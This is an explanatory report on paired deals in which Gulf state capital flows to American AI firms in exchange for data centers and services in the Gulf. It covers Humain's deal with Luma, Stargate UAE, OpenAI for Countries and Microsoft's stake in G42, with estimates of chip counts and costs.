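# Investment-for-localization bargains between AI firms and Gulf states

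## What do the two sides exchange in these deals?

Since 2024, the oil- and gas-rich monarchies of the Persian Gulf, chiefly the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar, have invested state money in American artificial-intelligence (AI) companies and in data centers in the United States. Over the same period, American firms have agreed to build data centers in the Gulf, open offices there and adapt their products to Arabic. A *paired deal* combines the two, with state capital going to an AI firm or US infrastructure and AI facilities or services going to the investing country. The second half is called *localization*, which means placing facilities, staff, services or legal control inside the host country. The US government is involved in most of these deals because exporting the advanced chips used in the data centers requires its permission.

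A November 2025 deal between Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, and Luma AI, a Californian video-generation start-up, includes each part of the exchange. Humain led a $900 million funding round for Luma. In the same announcement, Luma agreed to become a customer of Project Halo, a 2-gigawatt computing cluster that Humain plans to build in Saudi Arabia, and to work with Humain on models trained on Arabic and regional data. Martin (2025), in *Saudi firm backs US AI startup's $900 million fundraise*, reported that the "key commitment" was moving a large part of Luma's data infrastructure to the kingdom. Luma got money and computing power, while Saudi Arabia got a stake in a company worth more than $4 billion, a tenant for its data centers and a partner for Arabic products. Some of the $900 million will presumably return to Humain as payment for computing, so it is hard to judge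 the price of the investment or the computing separately.

### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Here the term refers to the leading general-purpose systems of firms such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, though companies also use "frontier" loosely to promote themselves, as Luma does. *Compute* is the computing power that such models need, measured in chips or in megawatts of data-center power.

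AI firms use compute for training and inference. *Training* produces a model by running a program through enormous quantities of text, images or video and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called *weights*, until the model performs well. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model. *Inference* is the use of the finished weights to answer requests. A Gulf data center may do either. Luma's chief executive, Amit Jain, spoke of Saudi Arabia as a center for inference, while HUMAIN promised that its site of more than 500 megawatts with Elon Musk's company xAI would provide both inference and support for training future versions of xAI's Grok model. Inference requires the weights to be on the machines that perform it, so the question of who has custody of them arises even at a site that does no training.

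A *sovereign wealth fund* is a state-owned investment fund. The most important ones here are the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF). They often act through companies. The PIF owns Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 set up MGX, a technology investment company, in 2024. According to a Gulf News column that is favorable to the region, MGX closed a fund of nearly $50 billion in the summer of 2026, with money from sovereign funds, pension funds and other outside institutions. The "state capital" in these deals can therefore include other people's savings, managed by a state-backed company.

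### From megawatts to chips

Announcements usually give the size of a data center in megawatts, because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. Converting megawatts into chips requires the power draw of a rack, a cabinet of linked processors. The American chip designer Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 of its Blackwell-generation processors. The market-research firm TrendForce forecast in *NVIDIA GB300 To Feature Enhanced Specifications* (2025) that each rack would draw 135 to 140 kilowatts. Lenovo, which sells the rack, lists 135 kilowatts with peaks of up to 155. Nvidia gives about 120 kilowatts for the preceding model, the GB200.

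The first stage of Stargate UAE, the data-center cluster that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle, is 200 megawatts. At 140 kilowatts per rack, that would power about 1,430 racks of 72 chips each, or roughly 100,000 chips as a first estimate.

It is also on the high side, since a data center needs power outside the racks for cooling, storage and networks. Two sets of figures can be used to check it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Taps Nvidia in $100B Compute Pact* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, equating 10 gigawatts with 4 to 5 million chips. In October 2026 Humain ordered Nvidia equipment in two batches, and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) gives the power and number of chips for each. One batch uses Blackwell chips in a different server design from the 72-chip rack, and the other uses Vera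 Rubin, the next generation.

| Basis of the estimate | Power per chip | Chips in 200 MW |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack alone (140 kW, 72 chips) | 1.9 kW | about 103,000 |
| Huang's equation (10 GW, 4–5 million chips) | 2.0–2.5 kW | 80,000–100,000 |
| Humain's Blackwell order (14 MW, 6,000 chips) | 2.3 kW | about 86,000 |
| Humain's Vera Rubin order (70 MW, 21,000 chips) | 3.3 kW | about 60,000 |

A developer that waits for Vera Rubin chips can power fewer of them with the same megawatts, but each does more computation. Chip counts are therefore useful for comparing sites only when the chips are from the same generation.

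In the week of the Luma deal, Humain also received Washington's approval to buy 35,000 Blackwell chips. It expected to need 400,000 over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. By the figures above, 35,000 chips use some 70 to 80 megawatts, about 4 percent of Project Halo's 2 gigawatts. Even 400,000 would use only 0.8 to 1.3 gigawatts, depending on the generation. Luma's first allotment was also far smaller than Project Halo, at 100 megawatts according to Middle East AI News' *Luma AI secures $900M in Series C round led by HUMAIN*.

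### What each party wants

AI firms need money largely to pay for compute. Anthropic's stock-market listing filing shows $8.9 billion of compute and infrastructure expense against revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Luma's need is smaller, but Jain gave Martin the same reason for its deal: "We need an immense amount of compute and we need to scale our research."

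Besides money, compute requires land, a power supply and permission to build, none of which a start-up can get quickly. The Gulf offers cheap energy, open land and governments that decide fast. By September 2026 Jain was putting energy first, calling it "the primary input for compute" in Arab News' *Luma AI CEO says Humain pact vital for next era* (2026). The Gulf also offers customers, since the state that invests controls ministries and large companies that may buy the product. Luma was soon in talks with the PIF and the companies it owns about using Luma's technology.

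Gulf governments want more from these deals than the financial gains they could get by buying shares. Martin places the Luma deal in a Saudi effort to draw investment into the kingdom instead of serving only as a pool of capital for companies abroad. Officials want the facilities, along with the skills and jobs they expect to follow. They also want control. Humain, AMD and Cisco spoke of Saudi "AI sovereignty" when they switched on new equipment in August 2026, as The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reported. The term means a country's ability to run its digital infrastructure with less reliance on others, though this equipment came from American suppliers. The governments also seek status. The UAE wants to be a global leader in AI by 2031, and Saudi Arabia wants to rank third as an AI hub after the United States and China.

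The Gulf states' underlying concern is income after oil. CNN (2025) described AI infrastructure as crucial to the region's post-oil future, and in October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said AI services could become an export business for the UAE. But EconoTimes found that G42's announcement named no overseas customers and gave no forecast of export revenue, and that Xiao's figure of about four billion people within reach of the campus came with no explanation of how it was calculated.

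A data center earns nothing without tenants, which helps explain why Humain, a state company, would finance a customer such as Luma. Humain plans 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain intends to sign customers first and then use their contracts to attract outside lenders and investors. Under that plan, Luma's promise to rent computing power would also help Humain raise money.

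The third party is the US government. Nvidia and AMD are American, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE both depend on US export approvals for advanced chips, so Washington can allow, delay or attach conditions to what the Gulf wants most from the bargain. The US government also wants investment at home and influence abroad, ahead of China. An analyst Goldman interviewed in *OpenAI's Stargate plans to sell 'democratic AI' to the world* saw the spread of American AI as a way to gain the kind of soft power that Chinese firms such as Huawei had won with telephone networks.

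### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

Deals involving Gulf money and American AI differ in who pays whom and in what the payer gets, though news reports tend to group them together.

In a *purely financial stake*, a fund buys shares hoping for a return, and the firm takes on no duty to locate anything in a particular place. QIA's participation in Anthropic's 2025 funding round appears to fit this description.

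In an *ordinary purchase of cloud services*, a company pays a Gulf provider for computing, so money flows into the Gulf instead of out of it. Nebius, a cloud company, has signed a preliminary framework to take up to 50 megawatts at a Saudi site that Humain is developing with the infrastructure firm DataVolt. EnterpriseAM describes the two sides as landlord and tenant, with no purchase of shares. According to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026), the software company Adobe is moving some of its regional AI work onto Humain's machines. Purchases like these bring AI work to the Gulf, but they are evidence of competitive prices or available capacity, and little evidence that state investment attracts it.

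A *paired deal* joins the two flows. Humain is both Luma's investor and its landlord.

Finally, a *firm may invest in a state-backed company*, as Microsoft did with G42 in 2024. AMD and Cisco have a venture with Humain that aims to build up to 1 gigawatt of AI infrastructure in Saudi Arabia by 2030. The foreign company gains some influence over its partner and a market for its products, such as the AMD chips used in the venture's data centers. The Gulf company gains technology and a powerful American partner with money at risk.

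One transaction can include several of these. AMD's investment arm also bought into Luma in the $900 million round, and Luma's first 100 megawatts come from the AMD–Humain venture. AMD is thus an investor in Luma, a partner of Humain and the supplier of the equipment.

### How tightly the money is tied to the location

Investment and localization are linked more tightly in some of these deals than in others. The link is tightest when both are terms of a single agreement, so that each side has a reason to withhold its half if the other fails to deliver. It is looser under a government framework, in which two states promise each other investment and facilities in general terms and companies then make their own contracts. It is loosest when a fund buys shares in a firm, the firm announces a Gulf facility within some months, and no document connects the two. In that case, the investment may not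 be the reason for the facility, since cheap power might have drawn the firm to the Gulf anyway.

In Luma's deal, the link between the investment and the Saudi computing is about as clear as such links get. The company announced the two together, and Martin reports the move of its infrastructure as part of the agreement. It is less clear how much Luma must move. Martin writes of a "large part" of its infrastructure, while Luma says only that it "will become a customer".

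The exchange is harder to identify in OpenAI's UAE project because Emirati money reaches the company in more than one way. MGX holds shares in OpenAI. In January 2025 it also joined OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank in a joint venture called Stargate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*, the venture aims to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. The plan for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, of which Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt, followed in May 2025. G42, a co-founder of MGX, is the builder.

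A documented government-level commitment links the campus to Emirati spending on data centers in the United States. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) records a UAE commitment to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. This *matched investment* ties the size of the US data centers to the size of those in the UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2025), announcing the campus on the same day, also said that a consortium led by G42 would build in the UAE and invest abroad, including in the United States.

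In the announcements, the only links between MGX's shares in OpenAI and the campus are timing and a common founder, G42. MGX also owns stakes in Anthropic and xAI, which looks more like a fund buying across the industry than payment for one building. But in spring 2025 OpenAI combined investment and infrastructure in one offer, OpenAI for Countries. A partner country would get data centers, a local version of ChatGPT and a joint fund for start-ups, and would also invest in the wider Stargate project. This general offer is not a contract with the UAE, but it makes it hard to believe that the parties treated the money and the location as separate subjects. The fairest classification is that a government framework links the infrastructure money to the campus, while only timing links the shares to it.

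### Older forms of the bargain

Governments traded access for local investment long before AI. In a *defense offset*, a state that buys foreign aircraft or missiles requires the manufacturer to place work, investment or technology in the buying country. *Local-content rules* apply the same idea more widely by favoring firms that produce, hire or keep offices locally. The state's leverage in both cases comes from what it buys, while in a paired deal it comes at least partly from what the state invests. The firm therefore receives capital as well as revenue, and the state becomes a part owner of the company it is bargaining with.

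Saudi Arabia uses both kinds of leverage. Around early 2024, it began to bar most foreign companies from government contracts unless they kept a regional headquarters in the kingdom. The stated aims, which are also common in offset deals, are to create jobs, keep spending inside the country and localize expertise. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Allows Contracting Exceptions for Firms without Regional HQ* reports that more than 700 multinationals had moved regional headquarters to Riyadh by early 2026, already above the target of 500 by 2030.

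Saudi Arabia's headquarters rule has exceptions. According to Zawya's *Saudi permits exemptions to enable government contracting with international companies*, a firm without a headquarters may still bid, but an agency may accept its bid only if no more than one bid meets the technical requirements, or if the firm's bid is the best after a full technical evaluation and at least 25 percent cheaper than the next best. Contracts of up to 1 million riyals (about $267,000) are exempt. An agency can also request a waiver for one project or for a set period, and Deloitte's *Contracting regulations for companies with no RHQ in KSA* describes the committee under the Ministry of Finance that decides on these requests. Semafor's *Saudi relaxes rules for foreign companies to establish headquarters in the country* (2026) dates the exemptions to the end of 2025 and describes them as a loosening.

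None of this gives much relief to an AI company that wants the Saudi state as a large customer. A national contract for AI services would be worth far more than 1 million riyals, and a 25 percent discount is a lot to give up to avoid opening an office in Riyadh. Luma opened a regional headquarters in the kingdom within months of Humain's investment, while it was courting the PIF's companies as customers. The contracting rule, the shareholder and the ordinary wish to be near buyers would all have given a firm in Luma's position reason to do so, and it is unclear which mattered most.

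## What did OpenAI and the UAE agree in Stargate UAE?

OpenAI's arrangement in Abu Dhabi involves two governments and six companies, and the parties spread its terms over several announcements in May 2025, whereas Luma dealt with one Saudi company and announced the money and the computing together. The arrangement began as a standard offer to governments that wanted their own version of Stargate, a program called OpenAI for Countries that OpenAI (2025) introduced on May 7. OpenAI hoped to sign 10 countries or regions in a first phase, and the UAE became the first to join two weeks after the program's introduction.

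### The offer to governments

OpenAI proposed to work with each partner in coordination with the US government. Its offer had five parts:

1. Data centers in the partner country. OpenAI argued that these would help a government keep control of its data, create local industries and adapt AI to its own information in private.
2. A customized ChatGPT for citizens, in the local language and suited to the local culture, to improve health care, education and public services.
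3. Continued work on security and safety controls as the models became more powerful, including physical protection of the data centers.
4. A national start-up fund, with money from the country and from OpenAI.
5. Investment by the partner country in "expanding the global Stargate Project", which OpenAI tied to continued American leadership in AI.

The investment clause makes this a paired deal. Under this offer, a government would not only pay for its own data center, as in an ordinary purchase, but also invest in OpenAI's wider building program, which in May 2025 consisted of one campus under construction in Abilene, Texas, and plans for more sites.

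OpenAI named no minimum sum and did not explain what a country would receive for its money, which could be shares in the venture, part of a building or interest on a loan. A country that got Stargate shares on the same terms as SoftBank would be making an ordinary investment, which it might have wanted to make anyway. The clause would be a cost if the country accepted worse terms to get its data center.

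OpenAI described the program as a way to spread "democratic AI" and offer an alternative to authoritarian uses of the technology. Under its definition, people can choose how they work with AI, governments do not use AI to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. The UAE was an odd first partner because it is a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's definition does not require elections, but the principle about government control applies to a state that would put the technology into its ministries. In May, OpenAI gave no test for whether a government meets these principles. It published further principles for the program that September, after signing the UAE.

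### The campus and the cluster

On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of data-center capacity, powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. The plan also included a science park. According to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

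The campus is based on a framework between the two governments called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The Commerce Department expected American hyperscalers to use the site to serve customers within 3,200 kilometers, an area that holds nearly half the world's population. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a signal needs at least 32 milliseconds to travel 3,200 kilometers and back, a delay short enough for chatbot users. Being close to customers is a reason to run inference in Abu Dhabi, but it matters little for training, where no customer is waiting for a reply.

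OpenAI joined the campus project on May 22, when it announced Stargate UAE with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and the American network-equipment maker Cisco. Stargate UAE accounts for 1 gigawatt of the campus's planned 5, though news reports often attribute all 5 to OpenAI. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026 and gave no date for the rest.

The UAE's terms include most of what OpenAI had offered two weeks earlier. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI listed the cluster and Emirati investment in US Stargate sites as "dual investments" and promised the country access to ChatGPT. It did not mention a start-up fund for the UAE.

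These terms date from 2025. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt plan after the Iran war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

### Who builds, owns, operates, pays and uses

One company may own a data center's land, building and power supply, another may own the servers, and a third may rent the servers and sell computing to its own customers. Stargate UAE has partners that could fill each role, but the launch announcement specifies only some of those assignments.

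*Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on the Emirati president's official website (mohamedbinzayed.ae), gives the fullest list of the partners' roles. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems. Cisco provides the network and "zero-trust" security, which requires every user and device to prove its identity before getting access. The page lists SoftBank as a partner but doesn't state its role.

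| | Announced in May 2025 | Left out of the launch announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | G42 | How the partners share construction costs |
| Owns | Nothing | Who owns the buildings and who owns the chips |
| Operates | OpenAI and Oracle | How the two divide the work |
| Pays | The UAE invests, with no sum given | Who buys the Nvidia systems, and what OpenAI pays for capacity |
| Uses | American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | How much capacity OpenAI gets, and how much goes to Emirati customers |

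The most important unknown is who owns the chips, which lose value quickly as better ones appear. If G42 owns them and rents them out, the Emirati side carries that risk, and OpenAI gets a large amount of computing without paying for it in advance. If Oracle buys them, much of the cost moves to an American company and the UAE spends less. Either arrangement would fit the statement that G42 builds Stargate UAE and OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

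The U.S. Department of Commerce described the site's computing resources as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". The two governments also agreed to strengthen know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies who is renting its machines. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, promised that every UAE government agency and commercial institution would be able to connect its data to the most advanced models. The department's description and Ellison's promise can both be true if Emirati ministries and companies buy their computing through an American or approved provider.

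Stargate UAE places machines in the country but gives the UAE limited legal control over them, since it cannot freely choose who uses the facility. The restriction suits Washington, which has to approve the chips. It also makes the site more attractive to OpenAI, since a customer would be less willing to put valuable models in a building where its competitors' governments could be tenants.

### What the matching promise would cost

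The parties described the UAE's matched investment in American data centers in different ways.

Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) gave the most exact terms. For every dollar the UAE invests in Stargate UAE and the broader campus, it would invest another dollar in US AI infrastructure, including Stargate. OpenAI confirmed that Emirati money would go into US Stargate sites but gave no ratio. The UAE was even less specific, announcing that its entities would expand their investments in American digital infrastructure "in projects such as Stargate U.S." The White House described the deal by the size and power of the data centers rather than by the dollars spent.

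A promise to match dollars can cost far more than a promise to match size. Suppose a 1-gigawatt data center costs $30 billion in either country and the UAE pays for all of its own. The dollar version would then require it to invest $30 billion in the United States. Under the White House wording, an Emirati fund could put $3 billion into a $30 billion American project and claim to have invested in a data center as large as the one at home. The commitment to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers allows that claim, but it is unclear whether Washington would accept it.

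The $30 billion figure comes from Reuters' reporting on the Abu Dhabi project. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) uses it in the headline but covers the redesign of the whole campus, so there is some doubt about whether the figure is for 1 gigawatt or 5. Chip prices suggest 1 gigawatt. At 80,000 to 100,000 Blackwell chips per 200 megawatts, a gigawatt holds 400,000 to 500,000 chips, so $30 billion would come to $60,000 to $75,000 per chip, including the building, power equipment and cooling. Spread over 5 gigawatts, it would come to only $12,000 to $15,000 per chip, less than the $30,000 to $40,000 that Nvidia's Huang said in 2024 a single Blackwell processor would cost. The $30 billion could therefore cover all 5 gigawatts only if it left out most of the chips.

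The table assumes a cost of $30 billion per gigawatt at each stage. The third column assumes that the UAE pays the full cost in Abu Dhabi. The last column assumes that it pays one-third and that American partners pay the rest.

| Capacity in Abu Dhabi | Cost there | Matching US investment if the UAE pays it all | Matching US investment if the UAE pays a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW (first stage) | $6 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion |
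| 1 GW (Stargate UAE) | $30 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 GW (whole campus) | $150 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |

Scaling the cost up to 5 gigawatts gives only a rough estimate, because later stages would use newer chips at different prices, and the real cost could be much higher. OpenAI has described its American program as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, fully matching the investment would cost $50 billion for Stargate UAE and $250 billion for the campus.

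These sums are well above the only estimate of actual spending from the time of the deal. A source told Axios that new Emirati investment through G42 could total $20 billion, with $8 billion to $10 billion each in the Gulf and the United States. At $30 billion per gigawatt, $8 billion to $10 billion would pay for roughly 270 to 330 megawatts, a little more than the first stage. The money could instead be the UAE's share of the full gigawatt, with Oracle or others paying for the chips. Axios gave no breakdown, so it is unclear which is right. The equal sums in the Gulf and the United States are consistent with the dollar-for-dollar ratio.

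When the UAE made this promise, it already had money in the American Stargate through MGX. Press reports in January 2025 put MGX's commitment at about $7 billion. That is less than a quarter of the $30 billion needed to match Stargate UAE in full, and under 5 percent of the $150 billion for the campus. But it would cover most of the $8 billion to $10 billion that Axios' source expected the UAE to spend in the United States. The parties did not say in May whether earlier investments count toward the match. If they do, the UAE had already met much of its near-term obligation when it made the promise.

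A similar doubt applies to the UAE's pledge, made earlier in 2025, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The Circuit's *Global energy leaders call for more AI investment at ADIPEC* (2025) gave the period as a decade, an average of $140 billion a year. It also described the roughly $200 billion of contracts from Trump's visit as a start on that pledge. Matching the whole campus would take $150 billion, about 11 percent of the $1.4 trillion, and matching Stargate UAE would take $30 billion, about 2 percent.

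The UAE's matching money seems more likely to count toward the $1.4 trillion it had already pledged to spend in the United States than to come on top of it, because OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as following from that pledge. If so, the deal moves money to American data centers from other American projects. The United States gains new investment only if the match is separate from the pledge. Axios' word "additional" does not settle the question, since it means in addition to the money spent in Abu Dhabi.

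### What "ChatGPT nationwide" meant

Axios also reported that the UAE would secure subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, for its entire population. OpenAI promised less, announcing that the UAE would become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", which would give people across the country "the ability to access OpenAI's technology". OpenAI did not mention Plus, free subscriptions or who would pay. The account of the deal on the Emirati president's website left out ChatGPT.

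The cost is another reason to doubt that the government agreed to buy ChatGPT Plus for every resident. Plus sold for $20 a month in the United States, so subscriptions for about 11 million residents would come to some $2.6 billion a year at the list price. Even with a large discount, the bill would have been large next to the $8 billion to $10 billion that Axios' source expected the UAE to spend in the Gulf, and the government would have had a popular benefit to announce.

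The official promise is therefore nationwide access, and the Plus claim comes only from Axios' report. Taken literally, the promise added little, since people in the UAE could already use ChatGPT. OpenAI may have meant wider use in institutions, because it also said the partnership would help the UAE use OpenAI's tools in government, energy, health care, education and transportation. The offer to governments had also included a version of ChatGPT customized for the country, but OpenAI did not repeat this in the UAE announcement.

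### The agreements of November 2026

The relationship has since grown through Abu Dhabi institutions. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, who then watched Abu Dhabi bodies sign four agreements with the company. The Emirati state news agency, WAM, listed them in *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يلتقي سام ألتمان*. Inception42, a G42 subsidiary that sells AI applications and consulting, is a party to three of the four.

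The most detailed agreement is with ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. ADNOC will use OpenAI Frontier, a platform for coordinating AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel* describes two initial uses, planning the development of oil fields and estimating the value of oil still in the ground. For planning, ADNOC currently runs its studies of the rock, the surface facilities and the economics one after another. It wants the new system to combine them, using data from thousands of wells, and expects to prepare complex plans in hours instead of months. For valuation, agents will continuously forecast supply, demand, prices and margins. Human experts will oversee consequential decisions.

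ADNOC's claims about speed are expectations, and it has not yet shown results from the new system. It has already given ChatGPT Enterprise to more than 40,000 employees and says adoption is above 97 percent. The new agreement also covers cybersecurity, joint development of AI products and staff training, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026).

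Under the Abu Dhabi government's agreement, officials will convert selected policies and rules into a form that software can read, so that AI can help with routine checks for permits and certificates. Each check will link back to the rule behind it, and officials will make the final decisions and answer for them. The emirate calls this a step toward the world's first "AI-native" government. According to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026), the work so far consists of a first pilot on food imports, which the emirate's agriculture and food safety authority is running.

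Mubadala signed an agreement with Inception42 and OpenAI to use AI in analyzing investments and spotting opportunities and risks. Inception42 and OpenAI also made a five-year agreement to promote AI in government, business and education across the UAE. Under this agreement, they will sell large organizations OpenAI's models together with Inception42's applications and consulting. WAM did not report a subscription for residents under any of the four agreements.

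This looks like an ordinary purchase of services, in which Abu Dhabi's institutions get OpenAI's products and OpenAI gets customers. The parties did not disclose the financial terms for ADNOC, according to *Estatal de petróleo dos Emirados Árabes faz parceria com OpenAI*, from the Brazilian news site TNOnline. WAM reported no new promise to invest in the United States.

The location of the computing connects these purchases to the wider bargain. ADNOC told the press that all the inference and the processing of its industrial data would take place on infrastructure in the UAE, with G42's support. The government's pilot likewise runs OpenAI's models on processors in Emirati data centers. This is a deeper form of localization than the 2025 promise of access, which specified only who could use the product. Neither ADNOC nor WAM identified the machines as part of Stargate UAE, so the agreements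 are evidence of local demand for OpenAI's models, but not evidence that the cluster is serving it.

The other connection is investment. Inc. Russia, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI was in talks to raise new investment, including from MGX, when the ADNOC agreement was signed. MGX's two founders, Mubadala and G42, are now both OpenAI's partners in these sales agreements. G42 builds OpenAI's data center, sells OpenAI's products through a subsidiary and is linked to OpenAI's shares through MGX. With this many ties, neither side needs to write an exchange of capital for customers into a contract, because each can see what it would lose by disappointing the other. The overlap could also arise simply because Abu Dhabi has a small number of state-backed groups, and any large AI company working there will deal with them repeatedly.

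### Stargate UK and the projects elsewhere

OpenAI wrote the investment clause for every country, but it apparently did not insist on the clause in its best-known European project.

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with Nvidia and Nscale, a British company that builds and rents out AI data centers. OpenAI would consider taking up to 8,000 Nvidia processors in early 2026 and could expand to 31,000 over time. The purpose was to run its models in Britain for customers that need their data to stay there, such as public services and financial firms. The announced terms did not include investment by the British government or a British fund in American data centers.

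Stargate UK was also much smaller. At 1.9 to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, 8,000 processors need about 15 to 20 megawatts and 31,000 need about 60 to 80. The first stage in Abu Dhabi alone is 200 megawatts. In April 2026 OpenAI put Stargate UK on hold, citing energy costs and regulation, two of the obstacles that Gulf governments promise to remove.

The announced terms of Stargate Norway, from July 2025, include no investment clause either. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker planned to jointly own a site near Narvik, with OpenAI as a customer. The partners named the owners at the start, unlike the partners in Stargate UAE.

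South Korea is a less clear case. OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK in October 2025 that covered memory chips for Stargate and possible data centers in Korea. Washington had separately used a tariff agreement to obtain the Korean government's promise of $350 billion of investment in the United States. A country can therefore host an OpenAI project and promise to invest in the United States without OpenAI's contract connecting the two.

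Among these four projects, only the UAE's ties a data center to investment in American AI infrastructure. Unlike Britain and Norway, the UAE needed Washington's case-by-case approval for the chips. It also had very large state funds ready to invest abroad, which Britain did not. But Norway's sovereign wealth fund is larger than any in Abu Dhabi, and the Norwegian state did not have to commit any of it, which suggests that wealth alone does not explain the investment clause. The need for American permission explains it better, and would also account for why the most specific versions of the matching promise refer to American data centers in general and not only to OpenAI's.

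## How do the Saudi, Qatari and Microsoft deals differ?

OpenAI's deal in Abu Dhabi sends Emirati money into American data centers. A year earlier, Microsoft put money into G42, the Emirati partner in both deals. Saudi Arabia's Humain has bought shares in some but not all of its American partners. Qatar's largest AI venture is between a state company and a Canadian asset manager, and no AI developer is a party to it.

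### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. According to Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024), the UAE's national security adviser oversees G42. The board seat therefore gave Microsoft insight into a company with close ties to the Emirati government when US officials were worried about G42's ties to China.

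Microsoft gained a customer as well as shares. Under the terms Microsoft (2024) published, G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the UAE's largest bank, would also move its data center to Azure and use software from G42's subsidiary Core42 to keep its data in line with UAE rules. So some of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment will return to it as cloud fees, as with Humain's investment in Luma. Microsoft and G42 also promised to support a $1 billion fund for developers, without saying how much each would contribute.

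The most unusual part of the deal was the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between Microsoft and G42. The companies wrote it in consultation with both governments, and Microsoft says it also revised the text in response to comments from Republicans and Democrats in Congress. The contract binds both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and know-your-customer checks. Washington's main way to enforce it is presumably to refuse the next chip license if it thinks either company has broken the agreement.

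Press reports in April 2024 said G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Microsoft's announcement did not mention China or Chinese equipment and promised only that both companies would comply with trade and security laws. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, has since told EnterpriseAM that G42 "divested" from the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. That could mean G42 ended its business with Huawei without replacing every machine, so the equipment's removal is less certain than the rest of the deal.

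In November 2025 Microsoft gave its total spending in the UAE from 2023 to 2029 as $15.2 billion. The table rounds Microsoft's figures.

| | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in G42 | $1.5 billion | none | $1.5 billion |
| Data centers and other capital spending | $4.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Local operating expenses and cost of goods sold | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
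| All spending | $7.3 billion | $7.9 billion | $15.2 billion |

The total that Microsoft calls an investment includes $3.6 billion (third row) in ordinary business costs, which any company with customers in the UAE would have to pay. The G42 stake is only a tenth of the total. Without it, Microsoft spends about $2 billion a year in both periods, so the plan keeps spending level for the rest of the decade. Microsoft also stressed that it was spending this money in the UAE, not raising it there, perhaps to criticize rivals that were raising money in Abu Dhabi.

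Microsoft was one of the few companies to get licenses to ship advanced chips to the UAE under the Biden administration, which it attributes to its work on the licenses' security conditions. Those licenses let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of GB300 systems.

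Microsoft's count of 60,400 A100 equivalents makes the new shipment sound larger than it is. By Nvidia's published figures, a Blackwell chip does about eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an A100, so the shipment would equal about 7,500 Blackwell chips. At 1.9 to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, these would need 14 to 19 megawatts, less than a tenth of the power for the first stage of Stargate UAE. This estimate is rough because Microsoft did not explain how it converted its chips to A100s. Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own. Since July 2026, a US rule has let it send chips to its UAE sites without a license.

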